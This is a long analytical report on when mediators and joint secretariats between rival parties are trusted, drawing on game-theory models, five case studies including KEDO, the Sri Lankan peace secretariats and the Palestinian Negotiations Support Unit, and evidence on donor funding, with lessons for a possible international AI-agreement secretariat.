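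Reputation can have the same effect. In the repeated version of the model, the parties stop hiring a go-between once she has vouched for somebody who then cheats. Suppose future work is worth F points to the woman who cares only about cooperation. Vouching for the unreliable B now earns her 4 points and carries a 60 per cent chance of losing F, so she warns A if F is above about 7. But F can be too large. Vouching for the reliable B earns her 9 points and carries a 10 per cent chance of losing F, so she refuses to vouch even for a government that nearly always keeps its word if F is above 90. If she also gained 5 points whenever B cheated A, F would have to be above about 12 before she warned A about the unreliable B.

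Kydd contrasts mediators who expect to do the job for years with President Clinton, who stood to gain a great deal from a settlement at Camp David in 2000 and was unlikely to mediate anything similar again. He suggests that United Nations mediators might have a long-term interest in being honest. This is encouraging for a permanent secretariat, but it is a closing remark in a theoretical paper, and he does not test it.

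### When "impartial" means something else

In *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, Rauchhaus (2006) studies warnings about the other side's resolve, as Kydd did in 2003, but concludes that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as impartial. Rauchhaus calls a mediator impartial if her favourite outcome lies between the two settlements under consideration, so she cares about the terms, whereas Kydd's unbiased mediator does not.

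In the accident-reporting example, the 24-hour deal is worth 100 points to A and the 72-hour deal is worth 47.5. Suppose a go-between's favourite deadline would give A 80 points, and she loses a point for every point by which the actual deal misses that figure. Rauchhaus would call her impartial because her favourite lies between the two deals. Kydd would call her biased towards A because, of the two deals, she prefers the 24-hour one, which misses by 20 points rather than 32.5. She will warn A honestly as long as she would lose between about 33 and 270 points from a collapse. If her favourite deadline gave A only 60 points, she would prefer the 72-hour deal and would warn A whether or not B was tough.

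Kydd notes that another pair of researchers, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, found biased mediators unconvincing, but their biased mediator does not mind if there is a war. All of these researchers agree that a mediator who cares only about peace has no credibility. The results otherwise depend on what else she wants and which question she is answering:

| What the go-between wants | Can A believe her warning that B is tough? | Can each side believe her when she vouches for the other? |
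|---|---|---|
| Any agreement at all | No | Only if she has a reputation to protect |
| A deal that favours A | Yes, unless she is more committed than A | A can, but B can only if her bias is slight and she has a reputation to protect |
| A deal that favours B | No | B can, but A can only if her bias is slight and she has a reputation to protect |
| A moderate deal | Sometimes, depending on how moderate | Yes, if she does not fear a collapse too much |

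### What happened in real conflicts

Rauchhaus also tested his theory on a database of disputes that rates each outside party's bias on a five-point scale, following the methods of an earlier analysis of 640 disputes between states since the Second World War. Impartial mediators again did better, which supports his theory. However, the models concern which deal a mediator privately wants, and the researchers who compiled the database could not observe that. They often had to infer bias from aid, public statements or past relations.

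In civil wars, by contrast, mediators who favoured the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements, according to Svensson (2007), *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers*, a study of mediation in internal armed conflicts between 1989 and 2003. Mediators who favoured the rebels had no effect on whether the two sides signed, according to a review of the study in Menninga (2024), *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*. Svensson argues that governments fear rebels might misuse any recognition and power they are given, and that rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator from the government's side.

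In *Who Brings Which Peace?*, Svensson (2009) compared the contents of peace agreements since 1989. He argues that neutral mediators have a reason to hurry the parties into a weaker agreement because they mainly want the war to end, while biased mediators make sure the text protects their own side. Agreements with biased mediators were more likely to include power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from outsiders. Mediators who favoured governments also tended to produce amnesties for the government side. These amnesties may make peace easier to reach, but Svensson accepts that they let human rights abusers go free.

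Svensson's results do not show that a neutral mediator would have done better by taking sides. He explains in *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013) that he counted a mediation effort as biased if any of the mediators was biased, so some of the successes came from teams that included both biased and neutral mediators. He also judged an agreement's quality by whether it contained provisions that earlier research had linked to lasting peace, rather than by whether the peace lasted. And a mediator with close ties to a government may succeed because she can offer it money or threaten to withdraw support, rather than because she is believed.

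Menninga studied teams of mediators. Almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator. She found that the two sides were more likely to reach an agreement if each had a sympathetic mediator, but only when the team was small. The team's balance also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, though not in the way she had expected. Her work could partly reconcile the other findings, since a balanced team contains biased mediators without being biased as a whole.

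All these comparisons share a problem. Governments and rebels tend to call in mediators when they cannot settle a dispute themselves, so mediators get the hard cases, and different mediators may get different ones. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediation is relatively ineffective, and that the outsiders most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, concludes that parties accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too strong, and that she can then be as effective as an unbiased one. Because these results conflict, it would be a mistake to choose an office's staff based on any one of them.

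### Matching the job to the office

None of these studies covered secretariats. Most of the statistics concern wars, and many of the mediators were powerful states. The mediators in the models also have no commitment to honesty for its own sake, which seems too harsh a view of career officials with professional rules to follow. The reasoning still helps show which of an office's jobs depend on trust in its motives.

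Record-keeping depends least on the office's preferences. If the office records that B's accident report arrived on 4 March and attaches the report, A can check the entry. Kydd's problem arises only when the listener cannot check. He mentions the private judges at medieval trade fairs who kept records of merchants accused of cheating. Before dealing with a stranger, a merchant could ask the judge whether that person had honoured past contracts. The judge had to record every accusation, whomever it concerned. This kind of impartiality is enough for most entries in a secretariat's register, but some require judgement, such as deciding when the 72 hours began. If the office is known to want a stricter deadline, the side that loses such a ruling will suspect the office's motives. So for disputed entries, the office must also be neutral or leave the question to the parties.

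Publishing the evidence would also make staff more careful. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more credible because their countries' media are more likely to expose a deception. A secretariat in any country can invite similar scrutiny, except of records it must keep confidential.

Judging resolve is the job for which a neutral office is least suited. Its staff rarely have independent information about what a government will accept, and they may have a strong interest in keeping the talks from collapsing. If the office exists only as long as the talks continue, its staff will lose their jobs when the talks fail. This puts them in much the same position as the go-between who warns A regardless of what she has learned, even if they have no view on the deadline. A permanent budget would reduce the temptation to give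 such warnings but would not give staff better information.

A government friendly to A could deliver the warning instead. Neutral parties can help find one. In the late 1980s, Sweden mediated between the United States, Israel's main supporter, and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Svensson credits Sweden's mediation with helping turn the United States from a supporter of one side into a peacemaker. A joint office could also try to copy Menninga's balanced teams by employing officials from each member country, as the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat does. But if Beijing believed a Chinese deputy because she shared its interests, Tokyo and Seoul would have good reason to stop confiding in her.

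Vouching for compliance suits a permanent office better, because its staff see how members behave over many years and can lose their reputation by praising a government that then cheats. They should want both sides to keep the rules, even if that means losing a deal, but they can have preferences about everything else. A register entry such as "B reported its last four accidents on time" only records what happened. The office vouches for B if it says "B will report the next one", which is a judgement that A may act on and later regret. A cautious office will offer only the record, and often that will be enough for A to make up its own mind.

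However, the reputation argument has a weakness when applied to secretariats. In Kydd's model, a mediator loses her job for vouching wrongly, but the director of a real office might lose hers for accurately reporting that a powerful member had broken a promise. She would have a reason to overlook the violation, and the weaker members, knowing this, would discount every favourable report about that government. They would have more reason to believe her if no single member could dismiss her or cut her office's budget.

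## How did such offices fare between parties in conflict?

Unlike a go-between in a model, which only has to decide what to say, a real office also has to find money, hire people and stay useful when the leaders above it quarrel. The five cases come from the Middle East, Sudan, Sri Lanka, North Korea and the uneasy partnership of China, Japan and South Korea. They include offices that openly served one side, because most offices that work between enemies do.

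### Advisers for the Palestinian negotiators

In 1999, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) was preparing to negotiate a permanent settlement with Israel, which had a full civil service behind its delegation. To narrow the gap, the British government began paying for a team of advisers to the PLO, the Negotiations Support Unit. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden later joined in funding it. *The Palestinian Negotiations Support Project*, a summary by DFID, the British aid ministry that managed the joint fund, puts the cost of one year's support at about £1.9 million, of which Britain would pay up to £424,000.

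A British consultancy, Adam Smith International, ran the unit until March 2010. In Hansard (2004), the official record of the British Parliament, Baroness Amos explains that the firm was accountable to the aid ministry for keeping to an agreed budget and objectives. The advisers therefore worked for the Palestinian leadership, while the firm that managed them answered to the British government. Another ministerial answer, in Hansard (2003), mentions no conditions on the money beyond the usual financial checks, but describes the project as supporting "those in the Palestinian Authority who are committed to peace". Palestinians who opposed the talks could fairly conclude that the unit was not there to advise them.

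The advisers wrote reference guides for the negotiators, drew up options for the leadership, and helped it explain its positions to Palestinian, Israeli and foreign audiences. When the formal talks collapsed, the unit turned to diplomatic efforts to restart them. It could keep going because its donors still wanted a settlement and because much of its work, such as preparing a legal position on borders, could be done years in advance and without Israeli negotiators.

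In 2010, the PLO's Negotiations Affairs Department asked to manage the project directly, and the donors agreed. The department evidently valued the work enough to want control of it.

In January 2011, the television network Al Jazeera began publishing more than 1,600 confidential Palestinian papers, many of them from the unit. They included minutes of meetings with Israeli and American officials. Palestinians could read that their negotiators had privately offered to let Israel keep most of its settlements in East Jerusalem. The chief negotiator, Saeb Erekat, announced his resignation the next month, saying the leak had come from his office.

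The minutes did so much damage because they were detailed. A new negotiator needs a full record of every offer, but that record is what a leader least wants to see on television. Neutrality would not have helped, because an office serving both sides would have held both sides' private offers, and a single leak could have embarrassed them both.

### The Nairobi secretariat and the war in Sudan

Sudan's government had been fighting the Sudan People's Liberation Movement, a southern rebel group, since 1983. In 1993, a regional organisation of states in and around the Horn of Africa, now called the Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), took up mediation. Sudan's president had proposed this, according to *Sudan IGAD Peace Process* (Young 2007), an evaluation for IGAD itself. He expected a fair hearing from Ethiopia and Eritrea, whose new leaders his government had helped when they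 were rebels.

Ethiopia, Eritrea, Kenya and Uganda, the four states on the Sudan peace committee, proposed a declaration that gave the south a right to self-determination if the country did not become democratic and secular. The rebels accepted it and the government refused. By late 1995, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda were sending troops into Sudan against the government, although they were supposed to be mediating the war. The government did not accept the declaration as a basis for talks until May 1998, the same month Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war with each other.

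The peace process had no permanent staff until July 1999. Civil society groups and the IGAD Partners Forum pressed for a standing office. The Forum was a group of mostly Western donors, which Norway and Italy co-chaired according to USIP, an American peace institute. IGAD's members agreed to set up the office in Nairobi with a mandate for "continuous and sustained mediation efforts", so it was a mediator's office as well as a secretariat. Kenya's president appointed the special envoy who led it. Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda each promised a full-time envoy but gave the job to their ambassadors in Nairobi instead.

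The new secretariat in Nairobi had trouble getting its funding. IGAD's headquarters in Djibouti wanted the donors' money to go into its own accounts, but the donors complained that the headquarters lacked accountability. Both the donors and the envoy, Daniel Mboya, claimed that the secretariat was severely short of funds. Mboya also had little political support, since the Kenyan president who had appointed him often refused even to see him. The talks of July 1999 made no substantive progress, and neither did two more rounds in 2000.

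In May 2002, a Kenyan general, Lazaro Sumbeiywo, took over as envoy. By then, IGAD no longer controlled most of the finances. Sumbeiywo's team included outside advisers and the regional ambassadors, and four Western states provided political support. Within three months of his appointment, the two sides signed a framework at Machakos, Kenya, for the negotiations, and on 9 January 2005 they signed the Comprehensive Peace Agreement.

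Young reports wide appreciation for how Sumbeiywo managed the talks, accounted for the money and stayed impartial. His evidence for good administration is partly indirect, because the people he interviewed seldom wanted to discuss the technical side and he took this to mean that it had worked. He had less than two months for the study, and Sumbeiywo and some of his staff declined to be interviewed. Still, his favorable account of the office carries more weight because he was critical of the process. Young (2005), in *Sudan*, had already complained that a handful of Western states led by the United States dominated the talks and brought in their own interests.

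The office deserves only part of the credit for the agreement. It had existed for nearly three years without achieving much, and the largest change after that was in Washington. Ylönen, in *Security regionalism and flaws of externally forged peace in Sudan*, writes that the talks sped up after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Young notes that President Bush had appointed a peace envoy for Sudan five days before the attacks, so American interest was already growing. *Peacemaking in the midst of war*, a paper on IGAD's role in the region, attributes the organisation's successes more to regional power politics than to its institutional strength. GSDRC, which summarises research on governance and development, adds that IGAD's nominal ownership was still useful because it attracted Western support and helped keep other interested states out.

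Abdelwahab, whom Young cites, argued that the first round of mediation in Sudan failed because the mediators had all become hostile to the government. Young replies that even more of the participants opposed the government in the second round, which succeeded. He attributes the difference to timing and a narrower aim. The mediators of the 1990s had sought a real solution to Sudan's conflicts, while those of 2002 looked for whatever both sides could accept.

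This narrow approach had drawbacks. The mediators left out other political parties and civil society, treated journalists as a threat, and relied heavily on two men, the rebel leader John Garang and the vice-president Ali Osman Taha. Garang died in a helicopter crash less than seven months after the signing. By April 2007, IGAD's ministers considered the agreement behind schedule. Nobody had archived the papers of the peace process, so even IGAD's evaluator could not consult them.

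The south voted for independence in 2011, and civil war broke out in the new country, South Sudan, in 2013. IGAD mediated again, with worse results. According to *Foxes Guarding the Henhouse* (2024), Uganda fought for the South Sudanese government, Sudan sent weapons to the opposition, and more weapons came in from Kenya. The members could not agree on vital issues and had less leverage over the parties. Members had also taken sides in the 1990s. Even a secretariat that keeps careful minutes and honest accounts cannot make its member states stop arming one of the parties.

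### Two peace secretariats in Sri Lanka

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (the Tamil Tigers) fought for decades for a separate state in northern and eastern Sri Lanka. In 1999, President Chandrika Kumaratunga asked Norway to open a dialogue with them. *Pawns of Peace* (Sørbø, Goodhand and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation for Norway's aid agency, reports that the Tigers had given her a list of five acceptable countries. She chose Norway because others on the list, such as Britain and Canada, might have had stronger interests and more leverage. The Tigers wanted a powerful mediator but settled for a government willing to deal with them.

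Each side then set up its own support office, called a peace secretariat. The government had been poorly prepared for earlier talks, so it opened its secretariat in February 2002, shortly before the two sides signed a ceasefire. The Tigers soon followed, partly to present themselves as the government's equal. *Peace secretariats and dialogue promotion*, an article from the peacebuilding charity Conciliation Resources, also describes a third office, which Muslim political parties founded because they wanted a place in the talks. According to USAID, an American aid programme helped develop it.

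Jayantha Dhanapala, a diplomat who once led the government's secretariat, compared its staff to the second row of a rugby scrum. *Between Negotiation Support, Relationship Building and Propaganda* (Hopp-Nishanka, 2012) quotes his speech, in which he explained that they supplied the papers, options and research that the politicians in front depended on. They also helped organise the delegations' travel to talks in Thailand, Norway, Germany and Japan, and supported the joint committees that the talks produced. The Tigers also had a more basic use for a secretariat, since it gave outsiders somewhere to contact an armed movement that was in hiding.

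The staff of the two offices got on well at first. Conciliation Resources credits this partly to the directors' personalities. They kept up working contacts even when the talks stalled, and at one stage had a dedicated telephone line between their offices.

The committees still did badly. One was meant to discuss the central political issues and never met. Another, on reducing military tensions, broke down after a Sri Lankan general submitted a plan that repeatedly called the Tigers terrorists. A third was supposed to handle urgent aid, but legal and bureaucratic obstacles kept the foreign money from reaching it. A competent secretariat might have caught the general's wording before the Tigers read it, but it could not have made either leadership discuss a political settlement that both preferred to put off.

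The government was also divided. The prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe, negotiated the ceasefire without Kumaratunga, who was still president and commander-in-chief. By her account, he told her about it after signing it. The Norwegians thought involving her would risk losing the agreement. So the government's negotiators, and the office that supported them, had the support of only part of the government.

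Norway had its own difficulties in Sri Lanka, because it was broker, aid donor and leader of the mission that monitored the ceasefire. As monitor, it had to report violations by the two sides whose goodwill it needed as broker, and the Tamil Tigers began extorting and abducting civilians almost as soon as the ceasefire started. Norway saw the danger and brought in the other Nordic countries as monitors, but it kept the leading role. Nationalists from the Sinhalese majority had burned an effigy of its envoy, Erik Solheim, as early as November 2000.

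The talks collapsed in 2003 after six rounds. As war approached, even the telephone line went dead. Conciliation Resources writes that the two secretariats effectively became "propaganda machines for the war" in 2007 and 2008. The government formally ended the ceasefire in January 2008. Shelling destroyed the Tigers' office that October, and the army defeated the movement in May 2009. The government closed its own secretariat two months later, which surprised the staff, who had begun planning to rebuild the war zones. Nobody had arranged to store the archives, and officials who later took on this work had to start without them.

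Sørbø and colleagues do not mainly blame Norway for the failure. They emphasise that neither side changed its idea of an acceptable settlement, and that a split among the Tigers in 2004 shifted the military balance towards the government. They could read the Norwegian foreign ministry's archives, but the senior Tigers were dead and the Sri Lankan government of the day did not give them access. Their account of what Norway knew is therefore much better supported than their account of what the two parties intended. Hopp-Nishanka, who studied the three secretariats, is more hopeful, arguing that such offices can help to change a conflict if their mandate and their staff's view of the job allow it. In Sri Lanka, however, the leaders who set the mandates could also change them.

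### An office to carry out a nuclear bargain

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) started work after the main deal had been made. In 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze and eventually dismantle its existing reactors, which were well suited to making plutonium for weapons. In return, it would get two reactors of a safer type, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The United States did not want to pay for this alone, so it founded KEDO with Japan and South Korea in March 1995. Ten more members joined over the next few years, including the European Union.

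KEDO was never neutral. It delivered what one side had promised, and North Korea was its customer rather than a member. It did not have to judge whether North Korea was keeping its promises, because International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors monitored the freeze. This division of work was sensible, since any argument about access to a building site might have become one about spying if KEDO's engineers had also been inspectors.

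*KEDO* (Aoki 2017) gives a full account of the finances. The reactors would cost an estimated $4.6 billion. South Korea offered to pay 70 per cent and Japan about $1 billion, which left a gap of roughly $400 million that the members hoped others would fill. Paying for the oil was a more urgent problem. The American secretary of state told Congress to expect an annual bill of $20 million to $30 million, which was far too low, and the new Republican majority disliked the deal. The European Union contributed $15 million a year for five years in exchange for a seat on the board, and Japan paid for an emergency fund. Oil deliveries to North Korea still often ran late, so KEDO's backers were behind on their own side of the agreement.

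Many of the Americans at the New York headquarters were contractors hired for the length of the project, while Japan and South Korea sent officials from various ministries for limited periods. Managers worked hard to make them feel that they belonged to the same organisation. They resorted to joint lunches and social gatherings, and dropped them once the staff no longer needed them.

None of the three founders had diplomatic relations with North Korea, so KEDO had to negotiate arrangements that are routine for other builders. Its employees entered the country on KEDO identity cards, which North Korea agreed to treat as passports. A small office at the building site in Kumho, with American, Japanese and South Korean staff, did the work of a consulate. It handled the case when a South Korean lorry driver hit a North Korean, and the driver had to go home. KEDO's unarmed guards quietly turned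 away a North Korean who asked for asylum in the compound.

Many disputes were about names and symbols. North Korea at first refused South Korean reactors, then wanted to call them American, while South Korea wanted to call them Korean. The two sides finally agreed on a technical description of the reactor type. KEDO's members also quarrelled among themselves. Japanese officials held up work because an environmental report mentioned the "East Sea", the Korean name for what Japan calls the Sea of Japan. The final text used just "Sea".

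Daily contact solved some problems that formal talks could not. In one negotiation, North Korea insisted that KEDO's ships switch off their communication and navigation equipment on entering port. A North Korean delegate took a South Korean aside, told him that colleagues were trying to overcome the military's objections, and asked for time. The two sides settled the matter at the next meeting. The delegate had spoken without a neutral messenger, but the South Korean lost little by waiting to see whether he was telling the truth. Choi Young Jin, KEDO's South Korean deputy head, called the arrangement "a camouflaged inter-Korean dialogue".

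KEDO could also be tough. When North Korea withdrew its workers in 2001 to demand higher pay, KEDO replaced them with workers from Uzbekistan, most of them ethnic Koreans. This cost more than the pay rise would have. Some members thought the expense was worth it to show they would not give in to unreasonable demands, but a secretariat for both sides should not think like a party to the dispute.

Workers poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002. Later that year, the United States confronted North Korea over a secret uranium programme, and the bargain began to collapse. Kerr reports in *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* that Washington repeatedly tried to persuade the board to end the project, but South Korea resisted. The board suspended construction in December 2003 and extended the suspension a year later. Fox News' *U.S., Allies to End N. Korea Reactor Project* describes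 the project as "kept barely alive" in case North Korea readmitted inspectors and gave up its weapons. The last workers left the site in January 2006, and the board terminated the project on 31 May.

KEDO announced that it would continue to exist until it had settled its debts and legal obligations, including those under its contract with the South Korean power company that was building the reactors.

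Aoki concludes that cooperation between the members made the project politically and financially possible, and that their quarrels never threatened it. Some of her best examples come from people who worked for KEDO and had reason to remember it kindly. *A look back at the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, goes further and calls KEDO's impact on North Korea profound. Such an impact seems very hard to measure. North Korea kept its main plutonium facilities frozen for about eight years, but it might have done so for the oil alone.

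### The Seoul secretariat when summits stopped

The Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat, which China, Japan and South Korea run jointly and fund in equal shares, has a far easier job because it does not have to end a war.

The secretariat has nevertheless stayed open through two long breaks between summits. The three countries' leaders did not meet between May 2012 and November 2015, while disputes over islands and wartime history strained relations. After the Chengdu summit in December 2019, they did not meet again until May 2024, a gap that included the pandemic and a bitter dispute between Japan and South Korea over wartime forced labour.

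It could do so because summits are only part of its work. The three environment ministers, for example, met every year during the first break. Ministers and officials can discuss air pollution without mentioning disputed islands, and such meetings carry little political risk at home. The equal funding shares probably helped too, since no government could complain that it was paying for another's project.

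The secretariat's survival is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because nobody has much reason to attack an office that can only suggest projects, and three large economies can easily afford it. Its staff may have made it easier to resume the summits by keeping records in order and maintaining contacts. But the leaders met again when relations between their governments improved, and nothing suggests that the secretariat caused that improvement.

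### What kept the offices open

The cases differ most in who could close the office and who still had a use for it:

| Office | Founders | Main funders | Staff | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations Support Unit | Britain and the PLO | Five European governments | Advisers under a British contractor | The PLO took over management in 2010 |
| Nairobi secretariat | IGAD's members, at donors' urging | Western donors | Kenyan envoy, outside advisers, regional ambassadors | It helped the parties reach an agreement in 2005 |
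| Sri Lankan peace secretariats | Each party for itself | American aid for the Muslim office | Each party's own people | War destroyed the Tigers' office, and the government closed its own in 2009 |
| KEDO | United States, Japan, South Korea | South Korea and Japan for the reactors, the United States and others for the oil | American contractors, Japanese and South Korean officials | The board suspended the project in 2003 and ended it in 2006 |
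| Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat | China, Japan, South Korea | The three governments equally | Seconded officials and local hires | It continued through two breaks in summits |

An office usually survived a breakdown if someone outside the dispute, or less angry about it, wanted to keep it. European donors kept funding the Palestinian unit after the talks with Israel collapsed. Donors had pushed IGAD to open the Nairobi secretariat when the peace process was already faltering, and the office was still open when American interest revived. For over two years, South Korea kept the United States from ending KEDO's project. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the government could close its secretariat at short notice because nobody else had a say.

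Offices also fared better when they had work that did not depend on the leaders. The Palestinian advisers could write papers, and the Seoul secretariat could support lower-level meetings. KEDO had much less to do once construction stopped, because a half-built reactor needs little more than guarding and maintenance.

Shared ownership made sudden closure harder, but it could also leave an office's future undecided. KEDO's board members disagreed about whether to end the project, so they suspended it. This kept open the chance of a revival, but the bills continued for two more years. A similar pause would be much cheaper for a small secretariat and might be worth planning for. The founders could agree, for instance, that if talks stop, two people will stay on for three years to look after the archive and answer messages.

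The Taliban's political office in Qatar shows why keeping an office through quiet periods could be useful. According to Conciliation Resources, it opened in 2013, closed for a time after a dispute over its flag, and then kept a low profile for several years. When the United States and the Taliban began direct talks in 2018, experienced representatives were still there to take part. If the office had closed permanently, the Americans would have had to identify their contacts again.

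None of the five offices kept doing its original job after a party that could wreck the agreement had given up on it. The Sri Lankan government's secretariat outlasted the formal talks by six years, but by the end it was producing propaganda. After its agreement ended, KEDO continued only to settle debts. The Palestinian unit and the Seoul secretariat did better, but the Palestinian leadership still wanted a state, and the three East Asian governments behind the secretariat still wanted some cooperation.

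Colombia's government peace office, which is not one of the five, is the best candidate for an office that outlived political will. It has existed for more than twenty years, and Conciliation Resources reports that it stayed active under Presidents Álvaro Uribe and Iván Duque, who publicly rejected negotiations with insurgents. But both men secretly kept in regular contact with armed groups, and a discreet office suited them because they had refused to be seen talking.

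### What five cases cannot prove

These cases cannot show how often such offices succeed, because each lasted long enough, or failed publicly enough, for somebody to write about it. Conciliation Resources notes that the work of peace secretariats often leaves few documents, because talks are confidential and armed groups may prefer not to write things down. If half of all such offices lost their funding and closed within a year, hardly anyone would study the ones that closed, and a reader who knew only the published cases would think that most offices last for years.

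The cases also cannot show which features made the difference. The Seoul secretariat has equal funding, rotating leadership and a founding treaty, and it has survived, but its members were also at peace and traded heavily with one another. The Sri Lankan secretariats had none of these advantages, so comparing the two cannot show whether equal funding would have helped in Sri Lanka. Five cases are too few to separate half a dozen possible causes, especially when well-designed offices tend to be set up for easier disputes.

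Comparing one office at different times is more informative than comparing different offices. The secretariat in Nairobi had the same mandate in 2000, when the talks made no progress, as in 2002, when the parties signed the Machakos framework, so the office alone was not enough to produce an agreement. A new envoy, a new funding arrangement and greater American interest all came at around the same time, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them mattered most.

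The sources come from organisations with a stake in the findings. IGAD paid for the evaluation of its own mediation, and Norway's aid agency paid for the evaluation of Norway's. Both evaluations are frank, perhaps because independent academics wrote them, but the organisations decided which questions to ask. The British summary of the Palestinian project lists the results that the donors expected but says little about whether they got them. The opposing parties' views are mostly missing. The sources include plenty on what donors thought of the Negotiations Support Unit but very little on what Israeli negotiators thought of it, although its papers were meant to persuade them.

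A better study would choose a set of negotiations before looking at how they ended, record which ones had a support office when they first broke down, and check how many resumed within, say, five years. The results would still need careful interpretation, because governments may be more willing to create an office when they already expect the talks to last.

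## How does donor money affect an office's neutrality?

Donors kept the Palestinian unit going and pressed for the Nairobi secretariat, but a donor that can keep an office open can usually also shrink it or choose which part of its work continues. Even without a bribe or an improper order, staff who keep honest minutes and treat every delegation fairly may spend most of their time on what the largest donor cares about.

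### Paying for some tasks and not others

Donors can steer an office most directly by earmarking their money for particular tasks. Suppose the members of an AI agreement ask their secretariat to train officials in developing countries and to send reminders to governments that miss the deadline for reporting serious accidents. Two donors pay for the training, which brings good publicity, but nobody pays for the reminders. The secretariat stops sending them even though the members never voted to drop the task, which benefits any donor that tends to report late.

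Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, argues that different funding rules amount to different ways of governing an organisation. Members who owe fixed dues decide together how to spend them, but their joint vote on the budget matters less when each donor decides how much to give and what for. Graham calls the outcome "an increasingly bilateral United Nations".

Graham (2024), in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, reports that donors earmarked 61 per cent of the UN's $60 billion budget in 2021. She traces this to small rule changes in the 1960s. Some of the UN's early aid programmes relied on voluntary money, but their rules prohibited earmarks. Then countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered extra money for particular purposes, and the UN changed the rules to accept it. Neither country meant to weaken member states' joint control. Some 40 years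 later, other donors were using the same rules to give earmarked money instead of unearmarked money.

A new AI office could easily repeat this. Its founders might allow earmarks for one popular project, such as translating safety guidance, and later find that most of the budget is earmarked. Graham's history is better evidence of how the rules changed than of what would have happened without those changes, since some donors might have given less.

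Giving members equal votes does not stop wealthy donors from controlling the money. Graham and Serdaru's *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* compares international funds for climate projects. The funds attached to development banks weight their members' votes. At the funds within the UN system, where poorer countries expect an equal say, wealthy countries pursued loose rules on earmarking, which let them control the money anyway.

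### Threatening to leave

In 2016, the UN included the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen in a published list of armies and armed groups that had committed grave violations against children. Daugirdas (2021) recounts in *Funding Global Governance* that Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for counter-terrorism and humanitarian relief unless Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon took the coalition off the list. Ban did so, then told reporters that he had faced "the very real prospect that millions of other children would suffer grievously" if countries withdrew their money.

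It is hard to say that Ban chose wrongly. A separate budget for the list would not have protected it, because Saudi Arabia threatened funding for other programmes. An office that keeps a register of broken promises faces the same risk if it also runs, for example, a popular training scheme that depends on money from a government in the register.

Ban was also unusual in admitting what had happened. Daugirdas suggests he may have felt freer to speak because he had only about seven months left in the job. Officials who still need a donor's help have good reason to keep quiet about its threats, so the known cases are probably a small share of the total.

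The danger grows when an office has few donors. Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80 per cent of the budget of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. Commentators whom Daugirdas cites blame this for the office's lack of interest in human rights violations that governments commit in the name of fighting terrorism. They may be right, but an office that needs governments to cooperate on counter-terrorism might have avoided the subject anyway.

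### Asking for reports and choosing staff

Donors that earmark money usually want to know how the office spent it. Suppose an office has four professional staff who each work 45 weeks a year, or 180 weeks in all. If six donors each want two reports a year, and each report takes one person a week and a half to write, the reports take 18 weeks, a tenth of the office's working time. Two reports that went to all six donors would take three weeks. Donors that get separate reports also learn more about the office's work than members that only pay their dues.

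Some conditions go further and restrict whom an office hires or where it spends the money. Daugirdas mentions donors that would give money to the World Health Organization (WHO) only if it hired their nationals for the project. Others tried to stop it from spending their money in countries they had sanctioned. WHO's lawyers screen funding agreements for such terms.

Donor governments may use staff and earmarks as partly interchangeable ways to keep control. A study of rich governments found that those with more of their own nationals on the UN's staff attached looser conditions to their money. This is only a correlation, but if governments do trade one form of control for the other, an office that bans earmarks should expect more pressure over its appointments.

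### Staying silent before anyone complains

A donor may not need to threaten anyone if the staff can guess what would annoy it. During the SARS outbreak in 2003, WHO's head, Gro Harlem Brundtland, said it would have been better if China had been more open in the early months. The criticism was fairly mild but attracted attention because WHO normally handles such matters in private. Two years later, governments revised the rules on disease outbreaks and required WHO's head to report on how well countries were carrying them out. Daugirdas writes that the reports have combined the data so that no country can be identified, and that WHO posts its analysis of alleged violations on a website closed to the public.

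Voluntary contributions make up more than 80 per cent of WHO's funding, which Daugirdas thinks may help to explain its caution. Another plausible explanation is that WHO needs governments to let its experts in when a new disease appears, which would give it a reason to be tactful even if every country paid fixed dues.

The UN human rights office is an exception. In 2019, it got 63 per cent of its $179 million budget from voluntary contributions, yet the High Commissioner often criticises governments in public. Criticism is part of the job, and a High Commissioner who never criticised anyone would seem to be failing at it. An AI secretariat with a clear duty to list whose reports are late might be similarly protected from donor pressure, because people would notice if it left a name out.

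Officials may also feel pressure to please governments when they seek another term. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, decided not to seek a second term because he feared that it might mean "bending a knee in supplication" to governments.

### Does spending follow donors or need?

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, is a useful test case because it depends almost entirely on voluntary money and the number of refugees in each country is a reasonable measure of need. A study of its finances from 1967 to 2016 examined whether it spent more in countries that mattered politically, economically or geographically to its main donors. The researchers built scores that combined the donors' interests in each country with their influence over the agency.

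Research on UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, found that donors' interests affected where the money went, but that the agency still served its worldwide mandate fairly consistently. The harm to its mandate was limited and was greatest during prominent refugee crises within Europe. This is good evidence against the view that donors simply control the organisations they fund. However, UNHCR has an unusually clear job, and outsiders can notice if it neglects a large refugee camp, whereas few people would notice if a small secretariat spent less time on one clause of an AI agreement.

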